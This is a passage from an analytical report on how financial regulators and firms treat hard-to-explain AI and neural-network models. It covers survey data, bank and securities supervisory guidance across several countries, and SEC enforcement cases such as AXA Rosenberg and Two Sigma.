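Of the firms that used AI, 81% applied some method of explanation. The most popular were rankings of input importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). These methods didn't give every firm a full understanding. Of the roughly 100 firms that used AI or planned to, about 72 applied an explanation method and around 46 reported only partial understanding, so at least 17 or so must have applied a method and still had only partial understanding.

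The regulators published a new edition of their survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. For 34% of respondents, limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI from outside suppliers. Yet suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The increase is uncertain because the two samples differ, but firms do rely on systems they don't fully understand. Only 24% said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

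| Survey | Stated concern | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mercer, 2026, 131 asset managers | Data 69%, regulation or compliance 59% | 55% use AI in an investment process, 5% give it some autonomy over decisions |
| Bank of England, 2024, 118 financial firms | Explainability a constraint for 79%, a large one for 16% | 75% use AI, and 81% of those apply an explanation method |
| DIGIT on the 2026 UK survey, 196 financial firms | Limited transparency of suppliers' AI 34% | 86% use AI, 2% of full respondents have broadly autonomous agents |

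Firms are much stricter about letting AI act on its own than about understanding its recommendations. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. Such a rule requires a person to approve the trade, but not necessarily to know why the model recommended it.

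Of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews. An allocator will therefore learn very little by asking only whether a manager has an AI policy.

### Whether explanations win trust

The surveys show that firms want explanations and use them, but not that an explanation makes an investor more willing to commit money, or that it should.

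CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) matches explanation methods to the needs of six groups: regulators and compliance officers, internal auditors, risk managers, data scientists, traders and portfolio managers, and retail customers. Risk managers, for example, need scenario analysis and stress tests, while portfolio managers need quick visual summaries of why exposure changed. The report analyzes people's jobs and does not survey their opinions. Institutional investment committees are not one of the six groups, although their members, like retail customers, have to judge a product that somebody else built.

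CFA Institute also warns that people often trust AI output and its explanations without examining them, which can confirm what they already believed. Granger had the opposite worry, citing research on "algorithm aversion" in which people preferred a human to do a job even when the evidence favoured a computer. The same committee might make both mistakes, rejecting a network that comes with no explanation and then accepting it too easily once somebody adds a convincing chart.

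The experiments with apartment prices and dog photographs give little evidence that explanations reliably raise trust. Seeing a model's coefficients did not make people follow its good forecasts more closely, and among people who got no warning about false clues, none of the explanations raised the median rating of the sound dog model. But the participants did not have a pension or a job at stake. It is still unknown whether a SHAP chart would persuade trustees to fund a strategy, or to keep it after a loss.

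An explanation that leads committees to approve more strategies does not necessarily improve their decisions. Suppose, hypothetically, that committees review 30 sound strategies and 70 flawed ones. Without explanations, they approve 50% of the sound strategies and 30% of the flawed ones, or 15 sound and 21 flawed. If a persuasive but uninformative explanation raises both approval rates by 20 percentage points, they approve 21 sound and 35 flawed. Total approvals rise from 36 to 56, but the share that are sound falls from 42% to 38%. An experiment would need to include flawed strategies to detect this effect.

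CFA Institute describes one alternative, "evaluative AI", in which the system presents evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the decision to a person. A committee might read evidence that a fund's profits came from small, illiquid stocks alongside evidence that they came from a real pattern. This should make it harder to approve a strategy because of a single persuasive explanation, though it takes more of the committee's time.

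Committees may soon get many of their explanations from language models. The law firm Cohen Milstein reports in *A Governance Imperative* (2026) that AI tools already draft investment memoranda and summarise managers' reports for pension funds. Mercer is developing a tool to help draft its due diligence documents. A committee could then read a language model's summary of a manager's explanation of an investment model, and would need a staff member to check the summary against the manager's test results.

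## What banking and insurance supervisors require of unexplained models

Bank and insurance supervisors have written the rules that deal most directly with opaque models. These rules cover investment arms inside banks and insurance groups but not most independent asset managers, so a network that picks stocks for a bank's fund business comes under guidance that doesn't apply to the same network at AQR or Aspect.

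### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

For fifteen years American banks followed SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the two agencies expected staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the output didn't seem to make sense. A 2021 OCC handbook covered explainability more directly. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank had to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use.

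In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) sent the same guidance to national banks and withdrew the handbook.

Under the new guidance, explanation is one option among several for validating a model. Validators should judge a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning its design, assumptions, data and early tests. The agencies write that evaluating the theory may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Under this wording, a bank could either present SHAP values for its network or compare the network with a linear regression.

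Validators should also carry out "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what happened. The bank sets its own limits for acceptable errors and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model that stays outside them. This works much better for loans than for stock returns. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default in a year, and 3% do. If defaults are independent, the gap is about seven standard errors, so the bank knows within a year that something is wrong. If a return model predicts a gain of 10% for a portfolio with 10% volatility, and the portfolio gains 5%, the gap is only half a standard error. Defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the loan result less decisive than it looks, but the difference between the two cases is still very large.

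Several limits weaken the guidance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Total assets are those on the bank's balance sheet, which usually excludes clients' investments, so a private bank with $5 billion of its own assets could manage $40 billion for clients and still fall below the threshold. The guidance may still apply to smaller banks that use many models or very complex ones.

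The guidance is also not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act against illegal conduct, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. A bank that cannot explain its network has broken no rule, but it would struggle to defend its risk management if the network caused a large loss and nobody had tested it properly.

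The guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as language models, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. The agencies said they would ask for information about how banks use them. Even so, examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In November, the OCC released *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners that uses the government's new term for AI.

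Examiners can use the OCC's supervisory framework to rank systems by the harm a failure could do, regardless of the technology. A simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Explainability is one of about nine risk factors in the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the framework creates no new obligations for banks.

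### A return network inside a bank

Suppose the asset-management arm of a bank with $200 billion in total assets wants to use the four-layer network from the benchmark study to run a $2 billion fund.

The asset-pricing network is within the scope of SR 26-2 because it applies statistical methods to data to produce numerical estimates and is neither generative nor agentic. If a fund used a language model to score the tone of earnings calls and a regression to turn the scores into forecasts, the guidance would cover only the regression. The bank would have to devise its own controls for the language model, which is harder to explain.

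How closely the bank should examine the network depends on its complexity, its purpose and the importance of its output. The network's complexity calls for closer examination, as does the size of the portfolio, which the agencies give as a way to measure exposure. Its purpose calls for less, because the agencies regard models that meet regulatory requirements or manage the bank's own financial risks as generally riskier than others, and a model that invests clients' money does neither. A bank could therefore give the network a lower risk rating than its clients would.

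Banks normally validate a model before using it, although a bank with an urgent business need can start earlier under tighter limits. The reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the network, enough independence to do so honestly and enough standing to get it changed. They also have to consider risks that several models share. If five of the bank's funds use networks trained on the same characteristics, approving each one separately would overlook the risk that all five fail together.

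Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that many rules tell firms how to handle changes to a model but don't make clear what counts as a change in an AI model, which is a further difficulty for models refitted every year. Validators would have to start again each year if every refit counted as a change, but if none did, they might approve one set of weights while the fund trades on another. A sensible compromise would be to approve the refitting procedure in advance and require a new review when the inputs or design change, or when the new network ranks stocks very differently from the old one.

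The bank could do all of this without being able to explain any of its trades. In that respect the American guidance is closer to Asness's position than to Lueck's, although it calls for much more than a good backtest.

### Britain, Canada and Switzerland

Other countries give explanation a larger role. The table follows Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' descriptions, except for the American text and the final version and start date of the Canadian guideline.

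| Country | Text | Treatment of models that are hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2, April 2026 | Interpretability measures are one way to assess soundness |
| United Kingdom | Model risk principles for banks, May 2023 | Poor explainability raises a model's complexity rating |
| Canada | Guideline E-23, final text September 2025, in force from 1 May 2027 | Under the 2023 draft, validators check that the people concerned can understand the model |
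| Switzerland | FINMA guidance, December 2024 | Closer review when a firm must justify decisions to investors, clients or others |
| United Arab Emirates | Model management standards, November 2022 | A bought model that the firm doesn't fully understand is unfit for use |

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority lets banks use opaque models, but these are more expensive to run because a higher complexity rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. If the checks cost an extra £500,000 a year, they would take 0.5% of a £100 million fund, which could offset much of the network's advantage, but only 0.01% of a £5 billion fund. The larger fund would probably face more checks because more money is at stake, but it could still afford them more easily.

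Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this kind of rating somewhat ironic, because supervisors end up asking for the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain. The rating makes more sense if it is used to decide where other checks are needed. In October 2025, British supervisors discussed explainability, validation and models bought from outside suppliers with risk managers from 21 firms, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*.

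Canada's guideline covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes machine learning. The test in the 2023 draft could be demanding for a network that predicts returns. If the people concerned include the investment committee, validators would have to find out whether its members understand the network, and a chart of input importance might not be enough. In separate work with the Global Risk Institute, the Canadian supervisor said that the right level of explanation depends on what needs explaining, who needs to know, how important the use is and how complex the model is.

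The Swiss guidance probably fits investment management best. FINMA, which supervises fund managers as well as banks and insurers, warns that people can't critically assess results they can't understand, explain or reproduce. Where a firm had to justify its decisions to investors or clients, FINMA looked at what drove the model and how it behaved under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust. A manager could prepare for this kind of review with the direct tests Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, for example by raising the turbulence input and recording how the portfolio changes.

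The rules differ most on models that a firm buys from a vendor. Japan's principles allow validation based on the best information available, while the Emirati standard prohibits using a purchased model that the firm doesn't fully understand. Under SR 26-2, a bank that can't see the vendor's code should still learn about the model's design, data and performance. A bank that licenses return forecasts from a vendor could meet the Japanese and American standards with careful testing. It would struggle to meet the Emirati standard with a deep network, even if the vendor disclosed all the weights.

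### The case for accepting limited explanations

The September 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues came from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, but it gives its authors' views, not official policy. They argue that many existing rules implicitly require explanation, because directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it, documents must set out its theory and assumptions, and validators must judge whether it is sound. A bank that uses a deep network may find these rules very hard to meet.

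CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, concludes that strictly applied rules "effectively prohibit the most advanced AI models". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues more cautiously call compliance "challenging" and suggest that supervisors could disallow complex models for regulatory purposes such as calculating a bank's minimum capital. Either way, banks would lose models that might manage risk better than simpler ones.

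They propose to start by making developers justify complexity. A bank would compare its network with simpler models across scenarios with very different inputs, and use the network only if the improvement was worth it. Supervisors could then go further and accept a network that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the bank would need safeguards:

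- frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of its output
- stricter control of its data
- human oversight
- circuit breakers that stop it in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, a plan to stop using it quickly when a flaw appears.

For models that calculate capital, supervisors could allow complex methods only for some kinds of risk, or set a higher minimum for the calculated requirement.

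Return models would have trouble qualifying, because the performance condition can be met only if someone can tell which model is better. For the network and challenger described earlier, that would take about 6.4 years of live returns, so a supervisor who insisted on live results would in effect refuse permission for years. Accepting a backtest would allow an immediate decision, but it is the kind of evidence that Arnott and colleagues distrust. A bank could partly avoid this problem by starting with a small fund, as Man Group did, and letting it grow as live results came in.

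Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want banks to apply explanation methods to opaque models but are doubtful about SHAP and LIME. Besides the faults described earlier, such as instability, an explanation that holds for one set of data may not hold for a wider one. There is also no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so a supervisor who receives a SHAP chart has no standard to check it against. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend using several methods instead of one, and more training for supervisors' own staff. But if nobody can confirm that an explanation is right, supervisors have to rely mainly on safeguards that don't depend on it.

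### Insurers and their own money

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors took a more cautious position in a July 2025 paper, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. The association advises national supervisors, so the paper doesn't bind insurers directly. It recommends that supervisors require insurers to give meaningful explanations of their AI systems' results, especially when those results could affect customers or the insurer's solvency.

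An insurer could meet this by using only simple models, or by using complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. An investment team that chose the second option would manage money with an interpretable model and use the neural network to find where that model might be wrong. The association also accepts complex models used with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risk is high or the tools are too limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Where it can't reach the desired level of explanation, it should document other protections, such as human oversight, and make sure the system fails safely in unfamiliar conditions.

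An unexplained model poses a greater solvency risk when it manages an insurer's own portfolio than when it manages a fund that a bank runs for clients. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of obligations, leaving $10 billion of capital. A neural network manages 5% of the assets, or $5 billion, in shares, and the shares fall by 40%. The insurer loses $2 billion, a fifth of its capital. If a bank's clients had owned the same shares, they would have borne the loss, and the bank would mainly have lost the fees on $2 billion, which at 0.5% come to $10 million a year.

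The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and supervisors, reached a similar position in a June 2026 draft on AI. In the draft, the FSB treats explanation as a means to accountability and sound models. A bank might accept an opaque fraud detector because it predicts so well, whereas a lending model may need more explanation. If extra testing, limits and oversight can't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm considers a more explainable system, even if it performs worse. The final report followed in October, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).

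The draft describes a case from the trading business of a large international bank. The bank expected a machine-learning model to outperform its existing model, but in tests the new one was not consistently better, including on stability. Its training data also didn't represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Complexity had made the new model harder to assess, but the test results alone would have justified the decision. This case resembles those in which committees turned down AI products for ordinary reasons.

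### Doubts about human review

Nearly all of these proposals rely partly on human oversight, but during 2026 officials became more doubtful about the "human in the loop", in which a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. Firms told the Bank of England that this approach was breaking down as AI spread (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*). In May, executives at the Bank and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Both discussions were mainly about generative and agentic systems, which can produce far more output than people can check.

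The number of trades is much less of a problem for a monthly return model. If a fund makes 500 trades a month, a person could spend five minutes reviewing each one in about 42 hours of work. But the reviewer can catch only obvious problems, such as a wrong price or a company that has just announced a fraud, and the review adds little if they approve everything else.

According to the FSB's draft, oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and firms should track how often they do. The draft treats constant approval as a possible sign of rubber-stamping and constant overriding as a possible sign of a problem with the system. It also describes looser forms of oversight, such as monitoring a system and stepping in when necessary, or keeping a switch that shuts it down.

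A fund can test whether its reviewers improve the portfolio or just slow it down by recording what the rejected trades would have earned. Suppose a reviewer rejects 25 trades a month, and these would have earned one percentage point less over the following month than the trades that went through. If the returns of individual stocks vary by about 10% a month around the market's, the difference would take about 400 rejections, or 16 months, to reach two standard errors, and longer if the rejected stocks tended to move together. That is still much faster than the tests most return models get.

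## What securities regulators require of asset managers

Independent asset managers such as AQR and Aspect answer mainly to securities regulators, who have written less about opaque models than bank supervisors have. In most places, including the US and Britain, a manager may trade clients' money on a model that nobody can explain, and no EU-wide rule forbids it. But the manager has to describe the strategy truthfully, test and monitor the model, put someone in charge of it and be able to shut it down. A few regulators also expect an explanation, most clearly in Germany and Abu Dhabi.

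### International guidance

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is a group of national securities regulators, which decide for themselves whether to adopt its guidance. IOSCO's *The use of artificial intelligence and machine learning by market intermediaries* (2021) also covers asset managers and contains six measures. Under three of them, regulators "should require" firms to test and monitor their algorithms continuously, employ people who can understand and challenge those algorithms, and oversee outside suppliers. Under the other three, which are worded less firmly, regulators "should consider requiring" a responsible senior manager, disclosure to clients, and controls on data quality.

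None of the six measures requires a firm to explain individual trades. But IOSCO lists explainability among its concerns and warns that using unexplainable algorithms to refine a trading strategy could bring "unacceptable levels of legal and regulatory risk". It doesn't specify which laws a firm might break.

The testing measure is hard to apply to a network that predicts returns. A firm should check that an algorithm behaves as expected in both calm and stressed markets before using it, but may not know what to expect from a network. The firm can still train the network on data up to the end of 2007, run it through 2008 and record its losses, turnover and largest positions. It can then compare the network's later behaviour with the range of those figures, even without a theory of why the network trades as it does.

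Many of the firms IOSCO questioned had no compliance staff with enough programming knowledge to challenge a machine-learning model. Some were avoiding or limiting machine learning until they could comply with the rules, so regulation can keep opaque models out of use even where no rule bans them. Firms disagreed about how much to tell clients, and some opposed disclosing their specific methods. IOSCO accepts that too much transparency could confuse people or help them exploit a model.

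In May 2026 IOSCO published a toolkit for supervisors, which Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes as non-binding and non-prescriptive. The toolkit includes questions that supervisors can ask during firm visits. Its record-keeping section calls for inventories of AI systems, logs of their results and "explainability of AI logic", according to XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026).

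Logs are easy to keep. A fund that averages ten three-layer networks from the benchmark study and retrains them once a year would need to store only about 300,000 weights a year. With those weights and each month's inputs, an investigator could reproduce any forecast exactly, even years later. But reproducing a forecast doesn't explain it, so the fund would need something more to satisfy a supervisor who asked about the model's logic.

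In IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said supervisors still expect a human "somewhere in the chain" and a way to switch the AI off. They also expect the board and senior managers to have enough training to understand what their staff present. Nathanail compared a model to an outside firm that values a fund's assets, because the manager stays responsible in both cases. A manager who buys forecasts from a vendor therefore can't pass responsibility to the vendor by contract.

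### Britain's named managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British asset managers, applies its existing rules to AI and confirmed in June 2026 that it had no plans for AI-specific ones, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Its priorities for asset managers that year included clear governance, oversight and risk management for AI. It also warned that many firms rely on the same outside suppliers.

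That month the FCA was discussing explainability and model testing with firms, according to FOW (2026). On 19 October it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists the three main themes as the treatment of retail customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which leaves out explainability. A parliamentary committee had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, but in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the FCA's findings reveal little about what the regulator expects.

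British firms must also name the senior managers responsible for particular activities. When a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for that area if it can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. For algorithmic trading, the FCA expects the firm to identify the responsible manager and its board to approve the governance framework. The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, left this regime unchanged, although A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

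A manager responsible for an opaque network can't show that they understood every trade, so they would need other evidence that they took reasonable steps, such as independent tests, position limits and records of disagreements with the research team. Personal liability may make the manager more cautious than the firm's shareholders would like, for much the same reason that members of investment committees want an explanation on file.

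### The European Union and its national regulators

In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a statement about AI in services to retail investors. It lists a potential lack of transparency among the risks. ESMA did not ban opaque models, but firms must still meet their ordinary duties under MiFID II, the EU law on investment services, including the duty to act in the client's best interest. FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services* adds that a firm's management body is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Because the statement covers retail services, it is only indirectly relevant to a fund that manages money for pension schemes.

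The technical standards under MiFID II come closer to requiring understanding. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must make sure its compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. Staff could meet this requirement by knowing which inputs the network uses, how the firm trains it and what limits apply to its orders, even if they can't say why the network bought a particular stock. The standards cover trading in which a computer decides the details of orders with little or no human involvement, so a fund whose network produces a monthly list for human traders may fall outside them.

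The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation. In finance, the list covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not portfolio management. Under the Act, a bank could therefore owe a customer an explanation for refusing a loan but not for how a similar network invested the customer's savings. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, but it did not propose adding portfolio management to the list.

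Some national regulators have asked for more. IOSCO's 2021 report summarises a 2018 study in which BaFin, the German regulator, makes firms responsible for guaranteeing that they can explain AI-based decisions. Supervisors would not accept any model presented as an "unexplainable black box". Taken literally, this would bar a firm from using a neural network that it admits it cannot explain.

BaFin defines explainability as the ability to determine the main factors behind an individual decision. A SHAP chart is meant to show those factors, and according to the study, new methods can give at least some insight into even very complex models. A German manager could therefore probably use a deep network with feature attribution. Convincing BaFin that the chart was accurate would be harder, since correlated inputs and retraining can both change how much importance the chart assigns to each input.

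In guidance that specifically mentions asset allocation, French regulators want firms to explain both how an algorithm works in general and why it chose one action over another. SHAP can mislead on the second point because two stocks with the same momentum score can get different SHAP values for it, as in the earlier small model. Changing one input and rerunning the model would explain the choice better.

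The Dutch regulator leaves more to the firm, which should determine how much explainability it needs to stay in control of its models.

### Abu Dhabi and Singapore

The regulator of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre sets the clearest requirement for investment managers, but it applies only to automated investment services, or robo-advisers. According to IOSCO, these firms must document the logic of their algorithms so that outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable", and the regulator may require an outside audit of a complex algorithm. A firm can make a network's forecasts traceable and repeatable by storing its weights and inputs, so explainability is the hardest of the three to achieve. Most robo-advisers in IOSCO's survey used simple rules and could comply easily. A robo-adviser that used a deep network would have to find out how much explanation the regulator considers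 sufficient.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks, insurers and fund managers, proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025). The draft included transparency and explainability among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to risk. A fund manager could therefore require less explanation of a network that suggests ideas to analysts than of one that decides the whole portfolio. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability a year after that.

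### The American fiduciary duty

American law has no explainability rule for asset managers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes advisers fiduciaries, who owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2019 that these duties require an adviser to have a reasonable belief that its advice is in the client's best interest, and to investigate investments well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

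People could disagree about whether a good backtest is enough for a reasonable belief. Those who think it is could cite Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, who found that published predictors, most of which came with explanations, held up no better than data-mined ones. They could argue that a careful test on new data should therefore count for at least as much as an explanation. Critics could reply that a manager who can't tell a real signal from leaked data hasn't investigated enough. On either view, the manager's case depends on the quality of the tests.

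Clients can also agree to the use of a model that can't be fully explained. The SEC says that an adviser and client may shape their relationship by agreement, with full and fair disclosure from the adviser and informed consent from the client, but the client can't waive the adviser's fiduciary duty altogether. Advisers must also give clients a document describing their methods of analysis, strategies and main risks. A manager could write in it that its model uses patterns its researchers sometimes can't explain, much as Asness has said in public, and a pension fund could decide on that basis whether to invest.

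In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have made opaque models harder for firms to use. It covered predictive technologies that advisers and brokers use in dealing with investors, including when they manage accounts. Firms would have had to evaluate whether a technology put their own interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate or neutralise the effect. A firm that didn't understand a technology well enough to evaluate it couldn't have used it. The SEC acknowledged that black boxes would be difficult to evaluate and suggested that some firms might add explainability features.

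Even so, many networks that forecast returns could probably have complied with the proposal. A network trained to minimise errors in forecasting returns from company characteristics does not take the adviser's own interests into account. The firm could have shown this from the list of inputs and the training objective, without explaining individual forecasts. It would have been much harder to show that a model complied if it also learned from data on fees or client behaviour. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

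| Regulator or law | Position on explainability for asset managers |
|---|---|
| IOSCO, 2021 guidance | A general expectation, but not one of the six measures |
| IOSCO, 2026 toolkit | Supervisors can ask for records of it (non-binding) |
| FCA | No specific rule, and not a main theme of the 2026 paper |
| ESMA | Lack of transparency named as a risk |
| EU AI Act | No high-risk duties for portfolio management |
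| BaFin (Germany) | Expected |
| Abu Dhabi | Required of robo-advisers |
| MAS (Singapore) | Expected in proportion to risk under the draft guidelines |
| SEC | Not mentioned in the 2019 statement of fiduciary duty |

### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

In 2011 three companies in the AXA Rosenberg group agreed to penalties in a settlement with the SEC over a mistake in the code of their investment model. One part of the software estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, used the estimates to choose portfolios. Some of the figures passed between them were decimals and others percentages, and the optimiser didn't convert them to the same units. It therefore gave too little weight to risks that many stocks share, such as exposure to one industry.

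Suppose a portfolio has 15% volatility from common factors and 5% from individual companies. The correct total is √(15² + 5²), or about 15.8%. If the program reads the first figure as 0.15%, the total comes out at about 5%, and the portfolio looks about a third as risky as it is.

An error entered AXA Rosenberg's model in 2007, and employees found it in June 2009. A senior official told them to keep quiet and didn't have it fixed straight away. The firm blamed poor performance on other causes and didn't tell clients about the error until April 2010. The SEC found that the firm had misled clients and lacked adequate procedures to make sure the model worked as intended. AXA Rosenberg paid $217 million to cover losses in more than 600 client portfolios, plus a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder, later paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry.

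Its makers had designed this model around economic ideas and could explain how it was supposed to work. It might have satisfied Lueck's condition. Neither its readability nor its economic reasoning prevented the error.

### Two Sigma's unlocked models

In January 2025, the SEC issued an order against two companies at Two Sigma, where some staff could change the stored parameters of live trading models without approval. Employees had identified this weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma didn't fix it until August 2023. From late 2021, one researcher used the access to alter 14 models, which led the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Some funds earned over $400 million more than they would have, while others earned about $165 million less.

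Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and paid penalties of $90 million. The SEC found that the firm had breached its fiduciary duty, failed to adopt adequate procedures and failed to supervise the researcher. The order also covered separation agreements that broke a rule protecting whistleblowers.

The firm could have detected the changes without understanding the models. For example, a program can calculate a short code (a checksum) from the parameter file every night, and any change to the file will change the code. This works equally well for three regression coefficients and a million network weights. It is harder to judge by eye whether a change to a large network matters, so its owner needs automatic controls more.

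### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC penalised two advisers for overstating their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' social media, banking and other data in machine-learning models to choose investments, but it had never built the ability to do so. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

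In October 2024, the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and two executives, who had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors with false statements about an AI-driven trading platform. The penalties came to $310,000.

The firms in these cases had exaggerated their AI, so opacity was not an issue. Their penalties were also tiny compared with those in the two model cases, where the firms managed far more money.

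### Looking for a counterexample

None of these firms paid a penalty for using a working model that was hard to understand. The closest to a counterexample is probably the SEC's 2018 action against four Transamerica companies. One of them, AEGON USA Investment Management, had told investors that quantitative models would drive its investment decisions. An inexperienced junior analyst had built the models alone, and they contained many errors. The firm used them without first confirming that they worked as intended. After finding errors, it stopped using the models but didn't tell investors why. The four companies paid $97.6 million, including a $36.3 million penalty.

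This case involved silence and a misleading description, but also trust in a model that nobody had properly checked. A manager who adopts a network because of its backtest, without looking for leaked data or coding errors, could end up in a similar position. The remedy would be to validate the network, which a firm can do without explaining each forecast.

In 2020 the SEC also acted against BlueCrest Capital Management, which paid $170 million over a conflict of interest and inadequate disclosure. BlueCrest had moved its best traders from its main client fund to an internal fund for its own staff and replaced them with an algorithm that did worse. The clients' complaint would have been just as strong if the algorithm had been a simple formula.

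| Case | Conduct that the SEC penalised | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Hidden coding error, misleading statements, weak controls | $25 million |
| Transamerica, 2018 | Unchecked models, misleading statements, silence about errors | $36.3 million |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | Known weakness left open, poor supervision | $90 million |
| Delphia, 2024 | False claims about AI | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | False claims about AI | $175,000 |
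| Rimar, 2024 | False claims about AI | $310,000 |

The cases are evidence that the SEC punishes concealment, weak controls and false statements, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate opacity. All of them ended in settlements, so no court tested the arguments, and none involved a deep network that lost clients a large amount for reasons nobody could find. Regulators also influence firms privately. A supervisor can persuade a manager during a visit to drop an opaque model without issuing a public order, and IOSCO's survey found firms that held back without such an order.

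### How opacity can still create liability

A manager who doesn't know what a model does can easily misdescribe it. Some of the charges in these cases require the SEC to show only negligence, so sincerely believing a false description is no defence to them. For example, a manager who trusted the inaccurate "change in recommendation" label in Kim, Jeong and Jang's model could have told clients that the fund followed a strategy it didn't.

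A fund's promises about how it invests can raise a similar problem. A fund that promises not to bet on industries can check this from its holdings, whatever model it uses. If it promises to buy companies "because they are undervalued", the holdings alone can't show whether that is the reason, since a network might select the same cheap shares because of their recent price moves. Describing what the fund holds and how it tests the model is safer than stating a reason for its trades.

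Opacity also makes it harder to tell clients why the fund lost money, because one year's returns rarely show whether the model is faulty. AXA Rosenberg got into trouble with regulators partly because it blamed other causes when some of its staff knew about the error. A manager who uses a neural network and blames "market conditions" without checking the data and code isn't concealing a known error, but still has no basis for the claim.

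A manager who advertises a network as "explainable" and shows clients a ranking of its inputs can be liable if the claim is inaccurate. The five highest-ranked inputs can differ between two training runs of the same network, and a firm that showed only the more appealing ranking would mislead clients about the strategy. A careful manager would tell clients which method produced the ranking and how much it changes when the firm retrains the network.
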